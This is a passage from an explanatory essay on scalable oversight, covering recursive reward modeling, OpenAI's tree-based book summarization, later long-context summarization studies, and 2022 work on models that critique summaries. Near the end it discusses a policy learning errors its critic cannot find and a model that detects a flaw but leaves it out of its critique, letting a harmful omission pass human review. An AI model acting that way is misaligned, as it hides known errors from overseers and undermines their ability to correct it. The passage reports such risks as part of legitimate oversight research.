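The team tried this on five small algorithmic problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one problem, the system had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle of up to 64 items. For 13 repetitions, the program had the system work out where the item is after 6, then where an item in that position will be after another 6, and looked up the last move itself. The system learned almost as quickly this way as it did from correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per problem, compared with tens of millions of correct examples.

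Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these experiments didn't show whether people can break interesting real tasks into parts. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the system does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small and the division inefficient, because even a 10% gain gives the system something to learn.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) applied a similar idea to judging. In recursive reward modeling, people first use a reward model to train an agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge another agent on a harder task, and so on. For example, directly rewarding an agent that writes fantasy novels would mean reading every novel, but assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler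 than writing a novel, so people could train the assistants first.

This assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, and that people divide the judging without leaving anything out. If nobody checks the dialogue, for example, the novelist agent gets no reward for writing it well. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' small mistakes would grow into larger ones further up the chain. They argued that if the errors stay bounded, one could justify the whole chain by induction, as in a proof about the natural numbers.

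By the time OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, recursive reward modeling was the basis of the company's main work on tasks that people can't judge directly, and the book model was one example of that work. But in 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there was still no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

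### What the book experiment simplified

In the general version of task decomposition, a model would have to learn how to divide the task. Wu and colleagues give the example of a research report on climate change interventions, where a useful subtask is to list the most promising ones. That list leads to narrower questions, such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. For books, the team used a fixed algorithm to cut the text into pieces, so the model only had to summarize.

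The team also began training on the smallest pieces instead of the whole tree of tasks. It kept the tree after training, whereas the system in iterated amplification learns to answer the original question in one step. A model that summarized a book in one step would need a much larger context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). It would also save little computing, because most of the computing goes into summarizing the smallest pieces.

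The experiment resembles recursive reward modeling if the summaries of parts of a book are treated as the assistants' reports, which people use to judge a summary of a longer passage. In *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI called the experiment the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. The claim is plausible because the earlier tests that Wu's team cites used toy algorithms or divided question-answering tasks only once.

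In an Alignment Forum thread, also titled *Summarizing books with human feedback*, one reader took the project for ordinary research on making models more capable. A commenter who referred to the project team as "we" replied that the main purpose was a first experiment in recursive oversight, and that in retrospect the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated divisions. Because a fixed algorithm divided each book, the experiment couldn't test whether people or models can find a good way to divide a task, which is the most uncertain part of amplification.

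### From 600 tokens to a whole book

If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it. If not, the program cuts it into pieces of similar length, preferably at chapter breaks or other gaps, and applies the same rule to each piece. It then joins the summaries, and the model summarizes the combined text. The exact cutting points depend on a random number, so the same model can produce different summaries of the same book.

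An average book yields about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens, which the team calls the leaves of the tree. The program joins their summaries in groups of 10 to 13, creating about 20 tasks at the next level. Above that, it joins up to eight summaries at a time, so 20 summaries become about three, and those three become one.

| Level | Tasks in an average book | What the model summarizes | Longest summary allowed |
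|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Second | About 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries, at most 1,664 tokens | 192 tokens |
| Third | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries, at most 1,536 tokens | 384 tokens |
| Top | 1 | About 3 summaries, at most 1,152 tokens | 384 tokens |

The task counts in the last two rows and the maximum lengths in the third column follow from the paper's limits. Most summaries were shorter than the limits.

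OpenAI's online demonstration includes a smaller tree for *Romeo and Juliet*, and Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* lists its word counts. The model summarized the play's 25,433 words in 72 section summaries totaling 5,809 words, condensed those into seven summaries totaling 692 words, and then condensed the seven into one of 116 words. On average, each section had about 350 words, and each of the seven middle tasks covered about ten section summaries, or 830 words.

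Someone who judges the final summary against the seven summaries below it reads 692 words, less than 3% of the play. For an average book, the top-level input is at most about 1% of the text. Wu's team timed the labelers in detail on the leaves, where reading took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary 4 minutes and comparing two summaries 1.5 minutes. Labelers usually compared three summaries of the same text with one another, which gave three comparisons for each reading.

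This saves time only because the model writes nearly all the summaries in the tree, and people write or judge only a sample of them. At 6.5 minutes each, the 200 leaf summaries alone would take a person almost 22 hours, much longer than reading the book and summarizing it directly.

### Earlier summaries as context

A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarize without knowing who the characters are. The model therefore also receives as many of its summaries of earlier parts as will fit, in order and from the same level of the tree. The team calls these the previous context. They also help each summary follow on from the one before, which matters because the program later joins the summaries together.

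The 2,048-token limit leaves room for few earlier summaries. A leaf task uses about 600 tokens for the passage and reserves 128 for its summary, so the remaining 1,300 or so can hold ten earlier summaries of the maximum length. Those ten cover about 5% of an average book. Shorter summaries let the model look further back, but the input for a leaf near the end of a long novel still contains no direct information about the beginning. At the second level, if all 13 summaries being summarized were as long as possible, there would be room for only one earlier summary.

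The team also tried including the original text of earlier passages, and the results were worse. The text contains more information than a summary, but there was too little room to use it.

Every task in the tree has the same form, consisting of earlier summaries, a text to summarize, and the "TL;DR:" prompt that Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019. Wu's team first tried separate models for the leaves and the level above, then found that one model for every level worked better.

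### What dividing the task gains

Wu's team listed three advantages of dividing the book besides saving labelers time and making the model's task easier. A person with the lower-level summaries can quickly write or check part of the work. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down the tree to the passage it came from. The method can also be applied to books of any length, regardless of the length of the books used in training.

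Tracing a summary's statements back to passages in the book helps a reader check an isolated fact, such as who inherits a house. It helps less when the summary has the wrong emphasis, because that fault doesn't come from any single passage, and it doesn't help a reader notice omissions.

A tree of four levels can cover about 640 to 830 leaves, or at least 380,000 tokens. A text eight times as long needs only one more level, and none of the individual tasks gets longer. But every extra level is another chance for the model to drop or distort something, so the summary of a longer book may be worse.

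### Training on one summary at a time

The training books came from GPT-3's training data. They were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words, and labelers skipped any that weren't narratives. The researchers chose novels because they expected them to be the hardest books to summarize. They used many of the same labelers as the 2020 project and again paid them by the hour.

Each round of training began with the best available model summarizing books from the leaves upward. The researchers then picked tasks from these trees for labelers, who first wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate. The team then followed the 2020 procedure of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and applying reinforcement learning, and repeated it many times.

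The instructions asked labelers to consider coverage, accuracy and coherence. At higher levels, labelers could also reward abstraction, which meant describing larger themes instead of listing events. To prevent the length bias of 2020, the team told labelers to judge each summary by how well it used its own length. If one summary had 100 tokens and another 200, the labeler was to decide which made better use of its tokens. Under this rule, a policy can't get better ratings simply by writing up to the limit.

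For most runs, the team set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.02, down from 0.05 for the final policies in 2020. A summary could now move 50 nats from the starting model before losing a point of reward, compared with 20 before. Over a 128-token leaf summary, 50 nats is about 0.39 per token, while 20 nats over a 48-token Reddit summary is about 0.42. The penalty was therefore looser per summary, but about as strict per token at the leaves.

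Each new round of reinforcement learning started from the latest model trained by imitation. The researchers had considered continuing from the previous reinforcement learning policy, but its summaries had lost variety. At one point the model strongly favored summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects".

In reinforcement learning, each summary was its own episode, so its score affected only that summary. A low score for a book's top-level summary did not penalize the 220 or so summaries below it. Amodei and colleagues had described a similar arrangement in 2016, in which a top-level agent assigns tasks to sub-agents and rewards each for its own part. The sub-agents then receive frequent rewards even when the top-level agent rarely receives one.

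Scoring each summary separately avoids having to work out which of 220 summaries spoiled the final one. But training then doesn't reward a leaf summary for being useful to the summaries built from it. Suppose a character hides a letter early in a novel, and its discovery decides the ending. The leaf summary's score depends on whether the letter seems important in that 600-token passage. If the leaf summary omits the letter and scores well, it keeps that score even if the ending makes no sense as a result.

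### Starting with the opening pages

The team first trained only on what it called the first leaves, the 10 to 13 pieces at the start of each book, totaling about 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. When those summaries looked reasonable, it added the second-level task that combines them, and called the whole group the first subtree. Later it trained on the full tree. The researchers had no fixed rule for moving to the next stage and did so when they thought the model was good enough.

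One reason for this order is that people can't usefully judge a summary of bad summaries. If the leaf summaries are confused, a labeler at the next level spends ten minutes on a text that no one could summarize well. In the full-tree phase, the researchers chose a level at random and then a task within it. If the four levels had equal chances, the single top-level task would come up as often as all 200 leaves combined.

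The order also reduces a problem the paper calls auto-induced distributional shift. Above the leaves, the model's input consists of its own earlier output. Suppose the model learns its second-level task from leaf summaries that always name the characters, and further training then makes it use more pronouns. Its second-level inputs will now differ from those it was trained on, although the books are the same. The problem is worst near the top of the tree and late in the book, where the input depends on the most earlier summaries. Training on the leaves first makes the higher-level inputs more settled by the time the model learns to use them.

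Wu's team didn't measure how serious the shift was. Extra training on the leaves generally led to better ratings at the second level, but that could also be because better inputs are easier to summarize. In reinforcement learning on the first subtree, the policy wrote the leaf summaries and then combined them, so it trained on its own current output. For the full tree, it did the same within each small group of tasks, but a model run beforehand produced the rest of the tree.

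Labelers also usually had more context than the model. They tended to work through a book's first pieces in one sitting, so by the sixth they had read the first five in full, while the model had only its summaries of them. A labeler could therefore prefer a summary for getting something right that could not be inferred from the model's input. The researchers later counted this mismatch among their mistakes.

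### Judging a summary by what went into it

The most important choice was to have labelers compare each summary only with its direct input. A second-level summary is supposed to describe the roughly 6,000 tokens of the book that its leaves cover, but the team told labelers to consider only the 10 to 13 leaf summaries it was written from. At the top of the tree, a labeler judged a summary of a whole novel by how well it summarized about three shorter summaries.

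This rule keeps the reading short, but it also prevents labelers from penalizing errors made at lower levels. If a leaf summary says that the wrong brother fired the gun, a second-level summary that repeats the mistake counts as accurate, and one that names the right brother counts as less accurate. Omissions also carry upward, since nobody above the leaves is asked whether something is missing from the book. If a fact had a 95% chance of surviving each of four levels intact, it would have about an 81% chance of reaching the final summary correctly, even though labelers at every level saw work that was 95% right.

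Wu and colleagues describe an alternative design in an appendix that they found more appealing. The task at every level would be to summarize the corresponding part of the book itself, with the lower-level summaries serving only as help. A labeler who found the input confusing or contradictory could go back to the original text. The reward at the top level would then be a judgment of how well the final summary summarized the book. The team decided against this design because its models couldn't take in enough text, the software would have been more complicated, and the labelers' work would have been somewhat harder.

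The alternative is closer to recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues had proposed. There, a person still judges the real result, with assistants to make that possible. In the book experiment, people judged some or all of the more than 200 separate summarizing tasks in each tree, and the training never included anyone's opinion of whether the final summary was true to the novel. The team collected those opinions only for its final evaluation, when it paid labelers to read 40 books in full.

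## How good the book summaries were, and where division failed

The 40 books in the final evaluation were the most popular titles of 2020 on the reader-review site Goodreads, 34 of them fiction. They came out too late to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries of it, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

### Ratings from people who had read the books

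Wu and colleagues tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. At each size, one model learned only by imitation, one by reinforcement learning on the full tree, and one by reinforcement learning on the first subtree, which is a book's opening passages plus the task of combining their summaries. Each model wrote three summaries per book, with the book cut in different places each time. For the imitation models, the team tried three settings for the randomness of the output and reported the best, which favored those models.

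More than 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI described as similar to the average human-written summary, and more than 15% scored 5. Each model was judged on 120 summaries, so only about six or seven of the best model's reached a 6, and its average score was well below that of the labelers' own summaries. Reinforcement learning clearly outperformed imitation at the larger model size, and did so by a smaller margin at the smaller size.

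Scores varied widely even for a single book. *Dear Edward* is a novel about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash. One summary from the larger reinforcement learning model scored 6.0, while an imitation summary that kept repeating the same sentence about the boy's fame scored 1.0. The better summary still contained a mistake. In it, Edward receives a letter from a man called Mark, who is leaving him $7.3 million, but according to the labeler's summary, Mark was on the plane and his brother gave Edward the money. The raters still gave the summary 6.0 for accuracy.

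### Two public benchmarks

The team also ran its models on BookSum, a dataset of well-known public-domain books with summaries from study-guide websites. BERTScore, in the last column below, uses the BERT model to compare the meanings of the words in a summary and its reference, so a summary can score well without repeating the reference's exact wording.

| Summaries from | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
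|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on BookSum | 39.46 | 7.69 | 0.060 |
| 6B, feedback on the full tree | 36.79 | 7.22 | 0.125 |
| 175B, feedback on the full tree | 41.51 | 10.46 | 0.182 |
| 175B, feedback on the first subtree | 43.19 | 10.63 | 0.178 |
| Book sentences chosen with the reference in hand | 46.62 | 9.17 | 0.082 |

These were the best published results at the time, but they are weak evidence of how good the final summaries were. Those summaries were much shorter than the references, so the team submitted the two or three summaries from the level below, joined together. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the books were in GPT-3's training data. After reading the trees, they believed the summaries mostly followed the text rather than the model's memory. But when they gave the model a copy of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters renamed, it still turned "you-know-who"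 back into Voldemort. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *BooookScore* that both the books and the reference summaries in BookSum are in the training data of later models. GPT-4 could complete several of the references from their opening words, and the group used newly published books instead.

The second benchmark, NarrativeQA, consists of questions about books and film scripts. A separate model answered them using the summaries instead of the full text. Its best ROUGE-L score was 21.55, while an earlier system that searched the full text had reached 32.0. OpenAI at first made a stronger claim about its result, then amended the announcement after learning of the higher score.

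GPT-3's results cast more serious doubt on the benchmark. Given a few example questions but no summary or book, the 175-billion-parameter version equaled or beat the best published results on every measure except ROUGE-L, where it came very close. It must have remembered much of the material. The question-answering model in the main test did worst when it received an empty summary, so the summaries supplied information, but some of that information may have come from the summarizer's memory.

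### Demonstrations against comparisons, hour for hour

Stiennon's group had left open whether its feedback models did better in 2020 because comparisons are a better kind of data or because its labelers were more careful than Reddit users. In the book project, the same trained labelers both wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, so Wu and colleagues could test this directly. They ran the test on the leaves at the start of each book, with a 6-billion-parameter model.

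The team trained three models by imitation, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. It then gave each of the first two one round of reinforcement learning, using about as many comparisons as demonstrations. The model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as the one trained on 10,000 demonstrations alone, and the model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than the one trained on 20,000 demonstrations alone.

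Including reading time, a demonstration took about 6.5 minutes and a comparison about 1.8 minutes. The table gives the labeling hours at these rates.

| Training data | Approximate hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 | Level with the next row |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 | Level with the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 | Worse than the next row |
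| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 | Significantly better |

In both cases the mixture took about a third less time, even though a comparison gives the model at most one bit of information (which summary was better) and a written summary can give it thousands. Demonstrations have diminishing returns because, once the model writes roughly as its labelers do, another example mostly repeats what it has already learned, while a comparison is about the mistakes it makes now.

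This answers much of the objection to the 2020 study. A 600-token passage is close in size to a Reddit post, and the models in the two studies were almost the same size. The 2021 results suggest that after about 10,000 demonstrations, the labelers' time was better spent on comparisons.

The evidence that comparisons use people's time more efficiently than demonstrations doesn't show that comparisons can replace demonstrations, because every reinforcement learning model started from one that had imitated thousands of demonstrations. It also leaves out computing, which reinforcement learning uses heavily. Nobody has shown the same efficiency advantage for whole books. The large model trained on feedback beat the large imitation model on whole books, but it had also learned from far more data.

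### Training higher up the tree

The models trained only on the first subtree had seen nothing beyond the opening of a book or above the second level, yet they summarized whole books about as well as the models trained on every level. The skill carried over to longer texts without extra labels, but the extra labels for the higher levels produced no measurable gain. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu's team had seen this in ratings of the separate tasks and decided, before the final evaluation, to use the earlier model for their other results.

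The researchers offered several explanations. They had hardly tuned the training settings of the largest models because each run was expensive. Labels from higher levels may also have been less reliable, since labelers agreed with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

The mixture of practice tasks may also have been wrong. Leaves make up nearly 90% of the tasks in a tree, but only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning. The best full-tree model was better than the first-subtree model at the higher levels and worse at the lower ones, and these differences roughly canceled out. The mixture can't explain the final model's lower ratings, which appeared at every level. That model's imitation and reward models did not look significantly worse on their usual measures, so the researchers suspected the reinforcement learning, though they could not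 rule out a bug or chance variation between runs.

The team also regretted starting with such long passages. The reward model worked less well on them than it had on Reddit posts, and the team might have seen progress much sooner with shorter ones.

These results make the project a weaker test of scalable oversight. The models' help saves labelers the most reading at the top of the tree, where human judgments improved the final summaries least. The whole-book ratings did not include a model trained only on leaves, so they don't measure how much even the second-level judgments added.

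### What the summaries got wrong

Whole-book summaries were rated much lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, as we would expect if errors accumulate from one level to the next.

The labelers' most common and serious complaint was that the model confused characters. It credited people with things that others had done, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the author. For example, its summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, which scored 2.0, confused the narrator, Finn, with her best friend, Mo. In the book, Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. In the summary, Mo dies instead and then notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. Because Finn narrates, most passages probably refer to her as "I", and a model given only one passage and a few earlier summaries has to guess who is speaking.

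The next complaint was that summaries missed the essence of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Many summaries listed events without describing characters' states of mind or connecting long chains of events. Wu and colleagues thought that more reinforcement learning at the top level might fix this, but they had found that training difficult. The model also focused more on the earlier parts of books and handled flashbacks badly.

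Some mistakes come from cutting a book into passages. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance with her. The model saw only the passage with the request, so it wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

The models did better on nonfiction, although they had trained mostly on novels. The six nonfiction books ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th out of 40 by the average rating of the models' summaries. Their average rank was 5, compared with about 20 expected by chance. A chapter of a history often makes a point that a reader can understand without the other chapters, so nonfiction may be easier to divide. But the models had also learned a lot about figures such as Obama in their original training, and the ratings can't separate the two explanations.

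### Can a slowly built theme survive?

The researchers suspected that better training might not fix some of the failures. Their example was a book in which small details imply growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in its chapter's summary, but together they form one of the book's main themes.

Suppose that 40 of a novel's 200 passages each contain a small slight between two sisters. A leaf summary has at most 128 tokens, enough for perhaps five facts, and five other facts in each passage matter more. All 40 leaf summaries leave out the slight, which is correct by the labelers' standard. The second-level summaries then don't mention the sisters' resentment, although it ran through a fifth of the book. Judging the leaf summaries more carefully wouldn't help, since the labeler would have to know how the book develops. Letting the labeler read the whole book wouldn't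 be enough either, because the model would still have to summarize each passage without knowing which details will matter.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that this ignorance causes the trouble, and that division alone does not destroy the information. The team ran the summarization model through the tree again, this time adding a NarrativeQA question to the prompt at every step and asking the model to answer it or, failing that, to summarize whatever was relevant. The researchers checked 100 questions themselves and judged that the resulting text answered 29 correctly and another 8 in part or by inference, compared with 10 and 12 for ordinary summaries from the tree. The sample is small. Many questions also seemed to be paired with the wrong book, so neither method could have scored close to 100.

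So a theme can still reach the final summary if someone asks about it. The sisters' slights would be kept if each of the 200 tasks included the question "Is there any sign of resentment between the sisters?" But someone has to think of the question first, and run the whole tree again for each one. This is easier with a clue in a detective story, because a reader who knows the solution knows what to look for on a second pass. If the first summary leaves out all the resentment, no one has a reason to look for it. The argument against division is therefore strongest for a single bottom-up pass with a fixed way of cutting the text, which is what the book model did.

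### Models that can read the whole book

Dividing the book made it fit the model's small context window and saved people from having to read all of it. Fitting the window matters much less now, because GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens and the books in the later studies averaged between about 120,000 and 190,000.

Researchers nevertheless kept the tree and dropped the human feedback. In hierarchical merging, an ordinary chat model follows written instructions to summarize each piece and then merge the summaries. Chang and colleagues compared this with incremental updating, in which the model goes through the book in order and revises one running summary. They used 100 recent books and paid four proofreaders to mark every confusing passage in GPT-4's summaries. The proofreaders marked 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones.

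The group then had GPT-4 do the marking and scored other models by the percentage of sentences without a problem. Merging worked about equally well with small and large pieces. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 91.1 with pieces of 2,048 tokens and 90.3 with pieces of 88,000. When updating, its score rose from 78.6 to 90.9 with the larger pieces, probably because an average book then needs only three revisions instead of about 93.

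These scores measure only whether a summary makes sense, because neither the proofreaders nor GPT-4 looked at the books. A clear summary of events that aren't in the book would score 100. The proofreaders didn't always prefer the more coherent text. They chose the merged summary overall 54% of the time and the updated one 44%, but found the updated one more detailed 83% of the time.

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read recent novels for pleasure to check summaries against the books, so they didn't have to pay for the reading. GPT-4 split 130 summaries of 26 books into 3,158 claims, and the readers marked each claim as true to the book or not. They also commented on each summary as a whole.

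| Model | Tokens per piece | Claims true to the book | Summaries with important omissions | Summaries with events out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% | 50% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% | 33% |

Claude 3 Opus could read most of these books in one go and was easily the most accurate, but it was also a different model, so we can't tell from the table how much of its lead came from reading the whole text. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are the closest pair, and Turbo was no more accurate with pieces almost 50 times as long. It made fewer mistakes about the order of events but left out important things more often, though with 26 books each difference comes to only three or four summaries.

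Reading the whole book at once also introduced a new fault. At least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book at the expense of the beginning. Chang and colleagues had noticed the same problem in Claude 2, which left out the whole first generation of a family saga. The 2021 model instead gave too much weight to the beginning. Its tree method gives every part of the book the same space at the first level, so a third of the story can't be skipped at that stage, though later levels can still leave out important material.

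Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, made the most direct comparison between summarizing a book in one prompt and summarizing it in pieces. They used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that can take in 128,000 tokens, to summarize 194 books published after 2022. In one condition, the model received the book in a single prompt, cut off at the end if it was too long. In another, it summarized pieces of up to 8,000 tokens and merged the summaries. With the 70-billion-parameter version, merging scored 42.2 and the single prompt 35.2 on a measure of how many facts a summary shares with a professional one. But merging was no more faithful to the book, scoring 57.8 to the single prompt's 57.9 on an automatic measure of agreement with the source. The single prompt was also at a disadvantage, because the average book was slightly longer than the limit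 and some lost their endings.

They proposed giving the model passages from the book along with the summaries it was merging. This resembles the design Wu and colleagues preferred but could not build, in which a labeler or model at a higher level can go back to the original text. The best version raised the shared-facts score to 45.6. In a hand check of summaries of one novel, 73% of this version's claims were correct, compared with 59% for plain merging and 60% for the single prompt. These percentages are consistent with about 22 claims per summary, so the lead over plain merging may be three claims. When passages replaced the summaries altogether, agreement with the source rose, but the shared-facts score fell to between 22 and 25. Like the summaries from the copying models of 2019, these stayed close to the text but missed important content.

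All of these comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be better at reading a whole novel. But division is still used. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for evaluating book summaries, uses merging and updating as its two standard ways of prompting a model when a book exceeds the model's limit.

### Letting the model choose the division

One question the book project left open was whether a model could learn to divide a task itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tried a version of this in *Recursive Language Models*. They store the text as a variable in a programming session and tell the model little more than the text's length. The model then writes code to search the text, split it up, send pieces to another language model and combine the answers. In their main tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the pieces.

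In one test, the model must sort nearly every line of a 131,000-token text into categories and then combine the results. GPT-5 scored 44 when it read everything at once and 56 with the recursive method. That is a modest gain on 50 tasks, and the recursive method cost about three times as much ($0.43 against $0.14 per task). In a harder version, the questions are about pairs of lines. The text was only 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's limit, but GPT-5 scored 0.1 when it read everything at once and 58 with the recursive method. The recursive method's score rose to 76 when the copies of the model could divide their own pieces further.

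None of these tasks involves summarizing a book, and all of them have correct answers. But adding up many small items that mean little on their own is similar to recognizing a slowly built theme, and division helped even though the text would have fit without it. The method also resembles the team's experiment with added questions more than its ordinary summaries, because each piece comes with an instruction about what to look for. On questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, the method scored 91, while an agent that repeatedly summarized what it had read as its memory filled up scored 70.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair because that agent wrote its summaries with GPT-5-nano, the weakest of the three models.

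### Who checks the summary?

Longer context windows have not removed the second reason for division, which is that people read slowly. The readers in Kim and colleagues' study already knew their books, but they still took about 11 hours to check five summaries and were paid $200 for the work. With a tree of summaries, they could have checked the final one in minutes, but only against the summaries below it.

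Kim and colleagues tested whether a model could do the checking instead. They gave Claude 3 Opus an entire book and one claim at a time and asked whether the claim was true. It was good at recognizing true claims. For false ones its F1 score was 0.58, the best of the methods they tried. (F1 combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of claims it marked false that were actually false, and 1 is perfect.) Half of the false claims they analyzed required indirect reasoning to refute, such as working out that a character was being protective when the summary described tension.

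Wu's team had already asked labelers to highlight the parts of a summary that were inaccurate, incoherent or poor in coverage. Training a model on these highlights before turning it into a reward model did not help, but the researchers had barely explored the idea and wanted to pursue it.

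## 2022: models that point out errors in summaries

In OpenAI's next summarization project, a model pointed out faults in a summary and people checked whether the criticisms were right. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used texts short enough for labelers to read and gave them a list of possible criticisms of each summary. Three of the seven authors had worked on the book project.

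### Summaries of one topic

The task was topic-based summarization, in which a summary covers a single aspect of a text. In one passage, a quiet king takes the narrator on adventures, and the last words reveal that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary of the story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the video game.

Labelers wrote more than 6,000 such questions, with summaries of up to a paragraph, for over 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose questions that a keyword search couldn't answer, and usually included one that the passage didn't cover, for which the right summary is empty.

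The team collected the rest of the data in rounds. It first trained a model to write the summaries. Labelers then listed the flaws in the model's summaries, most serious first, and often rewrote the summary to fix each flaw. If a labeler found nothing to criticize, the summary counted as flawless. The team also trained the model on these critiques. In the last round, labelers read 8 to 16 of the model's critiques per summary and marked the helpful ones. The training data for this task included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness.

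The researchers trained a single model on all of these tasks so that the critic would have all the knowledge the summarizer had. The model learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. It also learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary has a flaw and whether a critique is helpful. The probability it gives to "yes" serves as a score.

### Planted flaws

People who receive suggestions will probably list more flaws, but some of the suggestions may be wrong. To find out whether labelers were catching real errors, the team needed summaries with known flaws. It asked some labelers to write both an honest summary and a misleading one. The misleading summary had to contain a serious flaw that would take a reader a long time to find, such as a missing detail, and the writer recorded what the flaw was.

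Other labelers then wrote as many critiques as they could of three kinds of summary: the model's, the honest ones and the misleading ones. Half of these labelers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score, and could click a button to adopt one. The passages were longer than those in training so that the model's help would make more difference.

| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
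|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that labelers found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Overall, labelers with help found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. Labelers found 27% of the planted flaws without help and 45% with it, so they still missed more than half. The two rates each have a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The introduction to the paper gives this increase as 50%, but it is two thirds.

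The writers of the misleading summaries judged which critiques were valid. Their judgments imply that the model's help also increased the number of invalid critiques, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, which is roughly the same proportional increase as for valid ones. Assisted labelers adopted about as many critiques from the model as unassisted labelers wrote in total, so they must have written only about half as many themselves. Some of this drop is harmless, since labelers don't need to write a critique that is already on the list.

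Most of the additional critiques were minor, and most pointed out something missing. One summary printed in the paper, about Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, calls certain rights "foremost principals". All five of the model's critiques were about the spelling of "principals". Three gave the correct spelling, and the labeler marked them as helpful. The other two suggested adding an "l" or an "a". None mentioned whether the summary was true to the article.

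Critiques did less to improve the comparisons that RLHF relies on. The team had first tried to help labelers compare summaries, using the combined judgment of five unassisted labelers as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate. The model's critiques produced a small gain in accuracy that could have been noise, though comparisons became faster. The team dropped this experiment because it needed too much labeling. The team also never trained a summarizer on people's judgments made with the critic's help, so the paper doesn't show that helping people find flaws leads to better summaries.

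### Larger models and their own mistakes

Saunders and colleagues tested five models of different sizes. Labelers judged more than 30% of the best model's summaries to have no flaws, compared with less than 15% of the worst model's. The flaws in the better summaries were also harder to find. Even so, larger models gave helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than smaller models did of theirs.

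The researchers had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning. A policy trained to avoid criticism may learn to make errors that its critic can't find. Human critiques were also still helpful considerably more often than the best model's.

Large models could use critiques to improve their own summaries, but rewriting with a critique beat rewriting without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. Writing eight new summaries and choosing the one the model rated least flawed took about as much computing and worked about as well. Choosing among eight rewrites made without critiques may have worked better still. Small models gained nothing from rewriting.

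### Recognizing an error and explaining it

The paper compares three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (telling a good answer from a bad one) and critiquing (explaining to a person what is wrong). To put them on one scale, the team had the model write two summaries for the same question and tested two ways of choosing between them. In the first, they took the summary with the lower flaw score. In the second, they had the model criticize both summaries, asked a person to rate how valid and serious each criticism was, and took the summary that did better in those ratings.

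Labelers then compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one. Choosing at random would win 50% of the time. Choosing perfectly would win 75%, because the ordinary summary is one of the two candidates. Half the time a perfect chooser picks it, which is a tie and counts as half a win, and the other half it picks a better one (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1).

On topic-based summaries, choosing by the flaw score worked better than choosing with critiques, and the gap was about the same for models of every size. People chose better when they saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, but apparently still did worse than the flaw score. The larger models thus seemed to detect problems that they didn't explain.

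This matters for oversight because people can act only on the errors they know about. Suppose a model summarizes a report on a drug trial and omits that the researchers stopped the trial early. The model gives the summary a high flaw score, but when asked for a critique, it comments only on the wording. A labeler who relies on the critique approves the summary, and training on that approval makes such omissions more common.

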